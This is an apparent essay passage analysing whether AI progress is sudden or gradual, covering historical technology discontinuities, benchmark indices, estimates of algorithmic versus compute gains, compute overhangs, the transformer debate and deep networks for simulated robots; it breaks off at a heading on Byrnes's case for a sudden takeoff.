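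The study found jumps of ten years or more in 20 of the 38 trends. Twelve trends had at least one clear jump of more than a century. Ten events caused these largest jumps, including the first transatlantic telegraph, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the first nuclear weapons. On average, jumps of this size accounted for 14 percent of a trend's total progress, which fits Hanson's view that most progress comes in smaller steps.

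These rates are probably too high for technology in general. AI Impacts (2019) collected about ninety suggestions of possible jumps, partly by asking on social media, offering a bounty and searching for images of abrupt graphs. The group was deliberately looking for jumps and had no formal procedure for choosing among the suggestions. A separate estimate on the forum LessWrong, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, found 12 "big" jumps among 50 technologies. Its author guessed that about four would still count after closer investigation, and thought even that might be too many.

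The results also depend on what the researchers measured and how they extended the trend. The steamship Great Eastern of 1858 was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing linearly or exponentially. But warships of the period were growing faster than exponentially, and on that curve its lead was only 11 to 13 years. Grace (2020) notes in her summary of the survey that jumps were most common in single features of a product, such as size. Sixteen such trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. The Great Eastern was a commercial failure, and the first transatlantic telegraph was so slow that a message longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

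Only two of the trends, ImageNet and chess, concerned AI. Neither had a jump of ten years or more, and the ratings of chess programs rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. Grace acknowledges that two cases are weak evidence about AI as a whole. As Bensinger objected, the frequency of jumps in bridges and ships also cannot establish how powerful an undiscovered algorithm would be. An earlier AI Impacts page, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, called jumps of more than ten years rare but left out cases where a measure first rises from zero, which would include a method that had never worked before.

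The survey may be more useful for explaining how jumps happen. Grace points out that the Wright Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Aircraft got faster quickly, but they could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By then they were roughly four times as fast as the best liners, so the record jumped.

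AlexNet fits this pattern fairly well. Neural networks had been improving for years on digits and other small images, and Cireşan's team was already setting records with graphics cards in 2010, but they did not appear among the ImageNet winners until they could handle large photographs. Their progress on easier tasks would have given some warning that the ImageNet results alone did not. Grace also found that sharp changes in the rate of progress often accompanied jumps. In 14 of the 15 trends with such changes, at least one change coincided with a jump, though she described this as a quick observation that needed checking.

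### The same measure for language models

Modern AI progress has a better baseline than ImageNet had in 2012. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) merges the results of many benchmarks into one scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index of the research group Epoch AI. On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 2.65 and its earlier model o3 scored 2.51. The gain of 0.14 units equals about three months of progress at that rate. The jump above the trend is even smaller, because some improvement was expected in the time between the two releases.

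Scores on a single benchmark can rise much faster. Ho and colleagues note that models approach the top score on most benchmarks within years or even months of the benchmarks' introduction.

Converting such a rise into years of progress can give an almost meaningless answer. Suppose the best score on a new benchmark climbs from 1 to 80 percent in eight months. If scores had previously been rising by half a point a year, this would count as a jump of more than 150 years of progress, enough for AI Impacts' largest category. If they had not been rising at all, the calculation would divide by zero.

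The formula behind the merged scale explains part of the difference. Ho and colleagues assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is the sigmoid. A model far below the benchmark's difficulty scores close to zero, and one far above it scores close to 100 percent. Most of the movement happens in between.

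Suppose capability rises by the same amount every month while the score goes from 1 to 80 percent. At two-month intervals, the scores would be 1, 4, 17, 47 and 80 percent. The first four months add 16 points and the next four add 63, even though capability grows steadily. New benchmarks are especially likely to show this pattern because their designers usually choose tasks that current models fail.

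Steady progress can therefore produce a sudden rise on one benchmark, but so can developers focusing on that kind of task or finding a method that suddenly helps with it. Ho and colleagues found that some companies' models did better on certain benchmarks than their overall capability predicted. For example, Anthropic's Claude models did better than expected on a coding test and worse on one involving images. A merged index partly averages out such differences, so a leap in one skill moves it only a little.

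The index's steady rise is still informative because Ho and colleagues did not assume it. They fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks without using release dates, yet the estimated capability of the best models rose roughly in a straight line over time. However, the method gives each model a single number, so it could miss a large advance in a skill that few of the benchmarks test.

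ImageNet was also a single benchmark, but its scores were already in the steep part of the S-shaped curve when AlexNet arrived. Converting them to capability with the same formula puts AlexNet 3.7 years ahead of the trend, about the same as AI Impacts' middle estimate, so the curve explains little of AlexNet's lead. But averaging across benchmarks might have hidden much of that lead, because a 2012 index that combined image recognition with chess, speech and translation would have shown a large gain in one part and little immediate change in the others.

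## How much of later progress came from algorithms rather than compute?

Since 2012, developers have improved training methods and data while also using far more compute, so all three usually contribute to a better model. To separate the contributions, researchers estimate how much more compute older methods would have needed to match newer ones. For language models, the estimates range from less than twofold a year to 60-fold a year, largely because they measure different things. Recent experiments also suggest that most of the gain credited to algorithms came from two changes whose benefit grows with compute, in which case no single number can separate the contribution of algorithms from that of compute.

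### Compute-equivalent gain

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. Suppose an old training method needs 8 × 10²⁰ operations to bring the loss down to 3.0, and a new method needs 2 × 10²⁰. The new method's compute-equivalent gain at that loss is 4. A developer could get the old result with a quarter of the compute, or use the same compute as before and get a better model.

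Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define the gain as a function instead of a single number. For an old method A and a new method A′, the function f satisfies

performance of A with compute C = performance of A′ with compute C / f(C)

In the example, f(8 × 10²⁰) = 4. The improvement is scale-independent if f is the same at every C, and scale-dependent if f grows with C. Suppose the old method needs 10²³ operations to reach a loss of 2.5 and the new one needs 10²². The gain is then a factor of 10, which a test at the smaller scale would have understated.

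A compute-equivalent gain also means little unless the old method is named. Kaiming He's 30-layer network stalled, and no realistic amount of compute would have rescued it, so the gain from correcting its initial weights was practically infinite. But the repaired network offered no gain over the team's 14-layer network.

### Estimates from published models

The first well-known estimate, from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), used AlexNet's accuracy as a fixed target. It found that by 2019 a network could reach that accuracy with 44 times less training compute than AlexNet used, which means the compute needed had halved about every 16 months. Over the same period, the Moore's law trend in computer chips would have given an 11-fold improvement. The 44-fold figure depends partly on how long AlexNet was trained. AlexNet had 99.6 percent of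 its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and stopping there would have made the gain 30-fold.

The choice of target matters much more. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) repeated this kind of calculation for several accuracy targets, using a stricter measure that counts only a network's first guess. For a target of 60 percent, slightly below AlexNet's accuracy, the required compute halved every 7.7 months. For 88 percent, near the best results of the time, it halved every 0.67 months, which would be a gain of about 250,000-fold a year. That is implausible as a rate of research progress. The first network to reach a difficult target may use compute very inefficiently, so a slightly later one can look like an enormous advance.

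Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, avoided choosing a target by fitting a formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. In the formula, loss falls as a model gets more parameters, N, and more training tokens, D:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" treated better methods as fixed yearly percentage increases in a model's effective parameter count and effective training data, even if the actual amounts stayed the same. The best-fitting percentages implied that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over nine years, halving every 4.5 months would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 17 million, while halving every 14.3 months would reduce it by a factor of about 190.

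Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the gain from algorithms between 2014 and 2023 was 22,000-fold. Over the same years, the compute that developers used grew about a million-fold, so on a logarithmic scale compute accounted for a little under two thirds of the combined growth. They also divided up the improvement in the models' predictions directly, and credited 60 to 95 percent to scale and 5 to 40 percent to algorithms. The share credited to algorithms fell over time, from 41 percent between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 long short-term memory network (LSTM) to 7 percent between an early transformer and OpenAI's GPT-3.

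The transformer brought an estimated 7.2-fold gain, with an interval from 3.3 to 46. That equals nearly two years of algorithmic progress at the estimated pace, a smaller jump than AI Impacts estimated for AlexNet.

There are good reasons to doubt the 22,000-fold figure. The 2024 study found no pair of models in its data with even a 10,000-fold gain. It also assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could greatly bias the result, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author co-wrote the 2024 study, calls his argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

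### Most changes gave small gains

Gundlach's team tried to rebuild the 22,000-fold gain from its parts. They published their results in November 2025 and revised them in November 2026. The figures below are from the revision unless marked as from the first version.

They started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older one. The table shows how much compute each newer component saved.

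| Newer component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing before each sublayer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer instead of gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding (how the model represents word order) | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | less than 1.05 |

Researchers usually multiply such gains together, which overstates the total even when the separate gains are this small. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with older versions of four components: the activation function, the normalization, the position encoding and the learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the measured figure was 1.33. When they included the switch from an LSTM to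 a transformer, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9.

They compare this to putting a Ford Model T engine in a modern car, where it would perform worse than in a Model T because the other parts do not suit it. An ablation that swaps in one old component therefore includes the effect of the mismatch, overstating that component's contribution. In the 50-layer image networks described earlier, single ablations instead understated the total.

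Together, the changes that Gundlach's team tested gave less than a 10-fold gain at small scale. Using other researchers' results, the team estimated that the changes it had not tested would add less than another factor of 10. The combined gain would then be less than 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain the team was trying to explain.

### Two changes that matter more at scale

To find the rest, they trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on the same web text and measured how quickly each improved with compute. They assumed that even a perfect model would have a loss of 1.9 on this text, because language is partly unpredictable. For the best model at each level of compute, the remaining loss closely followed a power law:

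loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−a)

The exponent a was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. A larger exponent means that extra compute helps more. Switching from the LSTM to the transformer therefore improved scaling a lot, while the smaller changes made to transformers since 2017 hardly affected it.

The growth of the gain follows from these exponents. Setting the LSTM's loss equal to the modern transformer's and solving for the ratio of their compute gives

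f(C) ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28

so each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the transformer's advantage.

The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase into size. Under their rule, a developer with 100 times more compute would make the model 29 times larger but train it on only 3.5 times more text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that size and data should grow about equally, or roughly tenfold each for the same increase in compute. Later researchers traced the error in Kaplan's rule partly to the small models it was based on. Gundlach's team calculated the effect of this change from Hoffmann's published formula rather than testing it by experiment.

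The next table applies the fitted formulas for both changes.

| Compute used by the old method | Gain, LSTM to modern transformer | Gain, Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 7 | 2.6 |
| 10¹⁹ | 49 | 1.0 |
| 10²² | 340 | 3.4 |

At around 10¹⁹ operations, the two rules lead to nearly the same choices, so an experiment of that size would have shown no improvement. By 10²³, the newer rule cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 7.

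Gundlach's team extrapolated all the changes to the compute budgets of 2023 and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes multiply efficiency by about 1,270, which is 88 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, and everything else multiplies it by about 2.6. The 2024 estimate is about 6.5 times as large as this total, and better data or many small untested changes could explain the difference.

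### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, fewer than AlexNet. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training it took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations. The team's final experiments ran for three days on eight graphics cards. The conclusion about 2023 therefore extends a fitted line across about five powers of ten, so a small error in the line's slope would cause a large error in the 2023 estimate.

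In the paper's sensitivity test, the researchers varied the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25 percent in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed. The total ranged from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. The first version of the paper had put the total for 2023 at 6,930-fold, about twice the revised figure. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case, so that finding is more robust than the total.

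Tuning is another weakness, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach's team tuned the learning rate separately for each design, but they acknowledge that better settings might shrink the gap or even change the slopes.

They may also have missed a scale-dependent change. They counted mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some of the network's feed-forward parts, as a constant gain of at most 2-fold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found larger gains, which kept growing with compute. One found a 7-fold gain at 10²² operations, and the other found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but either result would raise the scale-dependent share.

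### Why the credit has no unique division

When an algorithm's benefit depends on scale, its contribution depends on whether it is measured before or after compute increases. Suppose a field switches from an old method to a new one and increases its compute from 1 unit to 1,000. With 1 unit, the new method does as well as the old one would with 2. With 1,000 units, it does as well as the old one would with 50,000. The total improvement equals that of using 50,000 times more compute with the old method. The algorithm contributes a factor of 2 if measured before the compute increase and a factor of 50 if measured after it.

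| Order of counting | Credit to the algorithm | Credit to compute | Algorithm's share (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method first, then more compute | 2× | 25,000× | 6% |
| More compute first, then new method | 50× | 1,000× | 36% |
| Average of the two orders | 10× | 5,000× | 21% |

The facts are the same in every row. The average is a Shapley value, a share calculated using a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result. The 2024 study used the same principle to divide the improvement in language models. This gives a fair compromise, but it does not show what would have happened if compute had stopped growing.

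Forethought used the first version's figures to answer that question. The reconstructed gain from 2017 to 2025 was 21,400-fold with compute rising as it did, but would have been 155-fold with compute held at 10¹⁸ operations. Most of that smaller gain came from one change, the switch to transformers.

The choice of which old method to compare against creates a similar problem. Suppose developers adopt a mixture-of-experts transformer and then change only the amount of compute. If the mixture always doubles efficiency, their efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer stays at 2. Relative to an LSTM, it rises by about 63 percent a year, according to the first version of the paper. A researcher who used the LSTM as the baseline would report rapid algorithmic progress even though the algorithms had not changed.

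The transformer would have been only a modest improvement without the extra compute, which would have helped much less on its own. This interdependence weakens the sharp distinction between methods and hardware drawn throughout the dispute over deep learning. It also bears on whether one new method could suddenly make existing computers more capable.

### Byrnes's breakdown

Steven Byrnes accepts much of Gundlach's analysis in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026. Drawing on it, he estimates that improvements to the learning algorithm itself, apart from the transformer, have raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. He allows a factor of 3 for mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5 for five smaller changes, and 2 for tricks that Gundlach's team left out.

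He puts other kinds of progress in separate categories. Some innovations let models handle longer texts, and he does not know how to measure their value. Others make better use of particular chips, but these gains are limited because a chip cannot be more than fully used. Better data is a third category. The last includes training on human feedback and step-by-step reasoning, which make models more useful rather than just cheaper to train.

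Byrnes uses these categories to question a rate of about 4-fold a year suggested by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Suppose a company buys more chips, and problems connecting them cut the usable share of their capacity from 60 to 40 percent. Its engineers then bring the figure back to 60. The company could call that a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but also counting the new chips at their full value would count the same improvement twice. Byrnes is guessing how Amodei arrived at the number, and he says he has never trained a language model.

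As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that this reduction could combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from better use of chips and 8 from better data. These factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to be plausible and did not measure them, so they show only that his account can fit the facts.

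### Catching up and pushing ahead

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports a far higher rate because it measures how quickly later developers reduce the compute needed to match an earlier result. For each of several scores on a combined index of benchmarks, it fits a line through the models that reached that score with less compute than any before them, and the slope gives the yearly reduction. Between 2023 and 2025, the median reduction was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. The paper forecasts a reduction of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

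One advantage later developers have over the first is distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of a larger language model's abilities with 3 percent of its training compute. Such figures exclude the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation can therefore greatly reduce the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability without giving developers the means to go beyond it.

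The lines are also based on few models, and one has a slope of 30,000-fold a year. Epoch AI shows how such a slope can arise by comparing OpenAI's GPT-5 with xAI's Grok 4. GPT-5 came out about a month later and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold saving were repeated every month, it would reach 5¹², or about 244-million-fold, in a year. But the two companies may have differed in efficiency all along.

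The merged index of AI benchmarks gives an estimate between these extremes. Ho and colleagues' 2025 study assumed that a model's capability is

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where b stands for the quality of its methods and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, whose members share a training recipe. The average was 0.168, so ten times more compute adds about 0.39 units. At the frontier, b rose by 0.297 units a year. The compute that would have had the same effect is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6-fold a year. By this estimate, slightly more than half of the frontier's yearly gain of 0.55 units would have happened with no growth in compute.

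But k came from only twelve models, and the result depends heavily on it. One Llama generation gives 4-fold a year, another gives 20-fold, and the full range is 1 to 50. The method also assumes that gains do not depend on scale. The study acknowledges that it lacked the data to test this, and Gundlach's experiments suggest the assumption is wrong.

### Better data

All of these estimates based on existing models count better training data as an algorithmic gain, because they attribute to algorithms any progress that compute does not explain. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that data accounts for most of this gain. Developers once trained models on barely filtered web pages, but now they filter heavily, pay experts to write examples, and use models to generate more text. Millidge also sees signs that true algorithmic progress, including new optimizers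 and reinforcement learning that works, has recently begun to contribute more. But reinforcement learning became possible partly because better data had produced better models to start from.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) tested this idea by training combinations of seven model recipes and seven public datasets from 2019 to 2025. It compared performance on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses on different texts are not comparable. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest dataset reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 compared with the oldest, and the newest recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. These factors correspond to efficiency gains of about 51 percent a year from data and 24 percent a year from methods, close to Byrnes's figure.

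Together, the newest recipe and dataset improved efficiency by about 57 percent a year, or 15-fold over six years. Multiplying their separate gains of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold would have given 44-fold. The researchers describe the gains as mostly independent because adding the separate effects predicted the benchmark scores fairly well, but the compute savings clearly overlapped.

These models were also small, and the balance may differ at the frontier. Careful data selection helps a small model a great deal because its capacity is limited. A large model can tolerate more mediocre text, and strict filtering leaves so little text that the model has to be trained on the same pages many times. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at small scale but hurt at large scale. Gundlach's team noted that at 10²⁰ to 10²² operations, most common web datasets were within a factor of 3 of each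 other in efficiency, though the creators of one dataset reported a 10-fold gain.

The experiment probably underestimates the benefit of better methods for another reason, also given in the paper. Much research on model design has aimed to keep very large networks trainable by preventing exploding gradients or memory shortages. These problems may not arise in training runs of 10¹⁹ operations, so the solutions appear to save no compute, much as residual connections did in shallow networks.

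The table sets the estimates side by side.

| Source | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Compute to reach a given loss on text, 2012–2023 | 2.8× |
| Byrnes | Learning algorithms only, since 2018, without the transformer | about 1.3× |
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Small models on easy benchmarks, 2019–2025 | 1.24× from methods, 1.51× from data |
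| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Methods and data of the most capable models | 6× (range 1 to 50) |
| MIRI | Least compute to match an existing model, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× |

The low figures cover only a few ingredients, while the high ones include data, distillation and some of the training that follows pretraining. Epoch AI's author guesses that the overall rate is about 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, but finds even that hard to reconcile with the models themselves. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so 10-fold a year would mean a nearly million-fold difference in efficiency, yet their designs are not that different. Scale-dependent gains could explain part of such a number. They explain recent progress less well because, as Epoch AI points out, models had kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data and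 reasoning training are more likely causes of that improvement. One estimate puts the gain from reasoning training at 10-fold, and pretraining experiments like Gundlach's do not cover it.

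## Can one new method make existing computers suddenly more capable?

A new method can suddenly make existing computers far more capable if the old method had stopped benefiting from extra compute. The unused computing power is called a compute overhang, and the gain from using it depends on how much more compute developers already have than the old method could use. People argue most about the transformer, because the recurrent networks it replaced seemed close to such a limit. A clearer but narrower case came in 2025, when researchers trained networks of up to 1,024 layers to control simulated robots. Steven Byrnes expects a future method to use a much larger overhang and lead quickly to superintelligence.

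### How large an overhang can be

Suppose a training method produces better models as compute increases up to 10²³ operations, after which more compute doesn't help. A laboratory with enough hardware for 10²⁶ operations then gets no better results from using all of it than from using a thousandth. If a new method matches the old one up to 10²³ operations and keeps improving along the same curve, the laboratory's first full-sized training run with it improves results as much as a 1,000-fold increase in usable compute would.

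A gain of this kind can be converted into years of ordinary hardware growth:

years = log(gain) / log(yearly growth in compute)

If compute grows fourfold a year, a 1,000-fold gain in efficiency is equivalent to about five years of compute growth (log 1,000 / log 4). A fix that doubles efficiency at every scale is equivalent to half a year.

Whether anyone would be surprised depends on how the overhang built up. If the laboratory's hardware had passed 10²³ operations five years earlier, its results would have been flat ever since, which would have been a warning, and the new method would only bring them back to the old trend. There would be no such warning if the hardware had been built for another purpose. For example, a future method that works quite differently from language models could run on the data centres built for them.

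An older method that stops improving altogether is an extreme case. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, LSTMs kept improving as compute grew, but more slowly than transformers. If compute grows fourfold each year, the researchers' rough extrapolation puts the transformer's advantage at 2.8 years of compute growth at 10¹⁹ operations and 4.2 years at 10²². Delaying the switch to transformers during that 1,000-fold increase would therefore have made the jump about 1.4 years larger. If LSTMs had stopped improving altogether, the delay would have made it five years larger.

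Paul Christiano expects competition to prevent large overhangs. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander illustrates Christiano's reasoning with a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. Christiano thinks something similar happened between chimpanzees and humans. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so small changes that would have made them much better at both might not happen for a long time. AI companies do select for useful abilities, and they would quickly make any simple change that improved their products tenfold.

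### Would progress have stopped without the transformer?

In the 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano said the transformer's measured advantage was too small to count against his view. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who had argued early that larger language models would keep improving, objected in the online comments. Branwen had hardly ever seen an LSTM with more than 100 million parameters, and thought this was because LSTMs stopped making good use of extra size at about that point. The evidence was a 2020 graph by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, in which transformers kept improving with size while LSTMs levelled off.

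Branwen also cited a study of speech models in which transformers needed about half as much compute as LSTMs for the same improvement, and their error fell faster with compute (an exponent of 0.197 versus 0.167). Extending both curves to 36,400 times more compute gave the transformer a roughly sixfold advantage. By the formula above, that is only about 1.3 years of hardware growth. Branwen considered this advantage a lower bound, because the speech models were already close to the lowest error possible on their task, which left little room for a difference to show.

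Branwen drew the strong conclusion from this that, without transformers, OpenAI would have spent perhaps $10 million on a recurrent version of GPT-3, got poor results, and given up. Other companies would not have built their own large models, and the field would have settled on networks of under 100 million parameters. The longer this lasted, the larger the overhang would have become.

Christiano replied that nobody can observe what would have happened "by simply looking", because it depends on what other researchers would have tried. Many researchers were already combining LSTMs with attention when the transformer appeared. The transformer kept attention and dropped the LSTM's word-by-word processing. Christiano asked whether Branwen was imagining a history in which researchers ignored attention after it was proposed in 2014, or one in which they used it widely to link one text to another,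 as in translation, but never to link words within a single text, as the transformer does. He added that he was less interested in an implausible scenario than in what actually happened.

The size of the gain at the time was also unclear. Another participant recalculated it from the translation results in the original transformer paper and got estimates ranging from no speed-up to more than 300-fold, depending on the measure. The estimates for French and German were very different.

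Christiano described what would change his mind. He agreed that takeoff would be fast if researchers with computing budgets of 10³⁰ operations were using methods that stop improving at 10²⁵, and a new method then gave more than a tenfold speed-up. That gap is 100,000-fold, or about eight years of fourfold annual growth. He also considered a modest improvement followed by an extremely rapid increase in spending. This would require budgets that were still small compared with the world's total computing power, and he expected most of the feasible increase to have happened before the final stage.

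Comparing models by the number of operations they use leaves out one of the transformer's advantages. A recurrent network such as an LSTM has to finish each word before starting the next, so it can leave much of a graphics card idle. During training, a transformer processes all the words of a text at once. Part of its gain may therefore have come from using hardware that recurrent networks left idle, even where they would have learned well from the same number of operations.

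### A recurrent network that scales

A redesign of the LSTM suggests that recurrent networks had not reached a fundamental limit. Sepp Hochreiter's group introduced the new design, called xLSTM, in 2024. It has a much larger memory, gates that can revise stored information more strongly, normalization, and residual connections. One version can also process a whole text in parallel during training. The group has trained an xLSTM with 7 billion parameters, 70 times the size at which Branwen thought LSTMs stalled.

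*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compares these networks with transformers at several compute budgets, choosing the best model size for each. The xLSTM consistently had the lower loss. For a given budget, the best xLSTM was larger than the best transformer but trained on a similar amount of text. A transformer has less compute left for parameters because it also compares each token with earlier ones. The best models of both kinds fell close to a single line relating loss to size, so a plausible explanation for the xLSTM's lead is that it has more parameters for the same compute.

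This is strong evidence that recurrent networks faced no permanent barrier. It is much weaker evidence that progress would have continued without the transformer, because the xLSTM's designers could draw on seven more years of research, including research on transformers. They also knew from the success of large transformers that scaling a language model was worth the money. A company deciding in 2019 whether to pay for a large recurrent network would not have known how to fix its weaknesses or what it might achieve.

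The transformer may have been less of a leap than it appears. In *You Could've Invented Transformers*, Branwen proposed a tutorial that would rebuild it in logical steps from n-gram models, which predict the next word from the previous few. If each step seems natural, someone else would probably have invented the transformer before long. But steps that seem natural to people who know the result may have been hard to find in advance, so a tutorial could not settle how big a leap it was.

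### A thousand layers for simulated robots

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, and its networks stayed shallow long after other fields had moved to hundreds of layers. Networks that control simulated robots typically have two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) combined three existing fixes to build much deeper networks. They put a residual connection around every four layers, applied layer normalization within each layer, and replaced ReLU with Swish, a smooth function that multiplies a unit's input z by σ(z).

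They added these fixes to an algorithm called contrastive reinforcement learning, which needs no human demonstrations or hand-designed rewards. It records the robot's attempts and learns to recognize which situations follow from which actions. One network turns the robot's current state s and action a into a list of numbers, and a second does the same for a possible goal g. A score f(s, a, g) measures how well the two lists match. Training minimizes

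−log( e^f(s,a,g) / Σⱼ e^f(s,a,gⱼ) )

where g is a state that came later in the same attempt and the sum also includes states from other attempts. The loss is small when the true later state scores much higher than the others. A third network, the actor, learns to choose actions that score well for the goal it has been given.

The researchers measured how many of 1,000 time steps the robot spent near its goal. The table shows eight of their ten tasks.

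| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, pushing (easy) | 308 | 762 | 2.5 |
| Arm, picking from a bin | 38 | 219 | 5.7 |
| Four-legged robot, hardest maze | 215 | 387 | 1.8 |
| Four-legged robot, big maze | 61 | 441 | 7.3 |
| Four-legged robot, U4 maze | 11.4 | 286 | 25 |
| Humanoid, open ground | 12.6 | 649 | 52 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 | 50 |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 | 1,051 |

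Kevin Wang and colleagues summarize the gains as 2-fold to 50-fold. The largest ratios come from tasks where the shallow network almost always failed. In the big maze, the humanoid robot was near its goal only 6 percent of the time, even after a 1,000-fold gain.

Performance often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising steadily. In the four-legged robot's big maze, the jump came at 8 layers. A humanoid with 4 layers fell or threw itself towards the goal, while one with 16 walked upright. In the U-shaped maze, performance improved greatly at 64 layers, but the robot still struggled with the wall. At 256 layers, it learned to vault over the wall.

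Size alone did not explain these results. On the humanoid task, doubling the depth from 4 to 8 layers helped more than making each layer eight times as wide. The widest network had about 35 million parameters, while a narrow network of 32 layers had about 2 million. Larger training batches made little difference to shallow networks but helped deep ones, so depth also made it worthwhile to spend compute on larger batches. Removing layer normalization hurt performance badly, and going back to ReLU limited the benefit of depth. Even with all three fixes, the actor's loss exploded at 1,024 layers, so the researchers kept the actor at 512 and used 1,024 only in the two networks that compute the score.

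This is a real overhang, because researchers had the computers for deeper networks and were not using them. Going from 4 to 64 layers raised training time on the humanoid task from 1.5 to 11 hours, and training 1,024 layers in the U-shaped maze took about five and a half days. But the ratios compare the deep network with a shallow version of the same algorithm, and a rival algorithm called soft actor-critic sometimes did much better than that shallow version. The 64-layer network beat all its rivals on eight of the ten tasks. On open ground, however, it needed 6.4 hours to pass the level that soft actor-critic reached in its full half-hour run, and in two of the humanoid mazes it never clearly passed soft actor-critic. The jump over the best available method was therefore smaller than 50-fold on tasks with some of the largest ratios.

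### How far the robot result carries over

A separate experiment helps explain the sudden jumps. Kevin Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on the same recorded attempts, which a third network had collected. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collecting network was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow. A better network explores more of the maze and so collects better data, which improves it further. A language model learning from a fixed collection of text cannot benefit from this feedback, because it doesn't gather its own data.

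The tasks also have thresholds. A robot that almost gets over a wall scores about as badly as one that never tries, so gradual improvement can look like a jump. The researchers tested another possible explanation, that deep networks learn to combine short routes into longer ones. They trained networks only on goals up to 3 units away, then tested them on goals up to 6 units away. The 4-layer network reached only the easiest of these goals, while the 64-layer network sometimes reached the hardest. This suggests that the deeper network had learned a skill the shallow one lacked.

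The same fixes did little for most other algorithms. Soft actor-critic and two related methods either gained nothing beyond four layers or got worse. Contrastive learning from recorded data, with no new exploration, performed much worse as networks got deeper in two of three environments. So a fix can release a large overhang for one algorithm and almost none for related ones, even on similar tasks.

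Simulation gave the experiment unusually favourable conditions. The program ran 512 copies of the environment at once and collected 100 million to 400 million time steps per task, far more than a physical robot could easily provide. The result shows that simple, known fixes can still produce sudden gains in an area of AI where few people have tried them. It is much weaker evidence about language models, which already use all three kinds of fix and receive far more engineering effort.

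### Byrnes's case for a sudden takeoff

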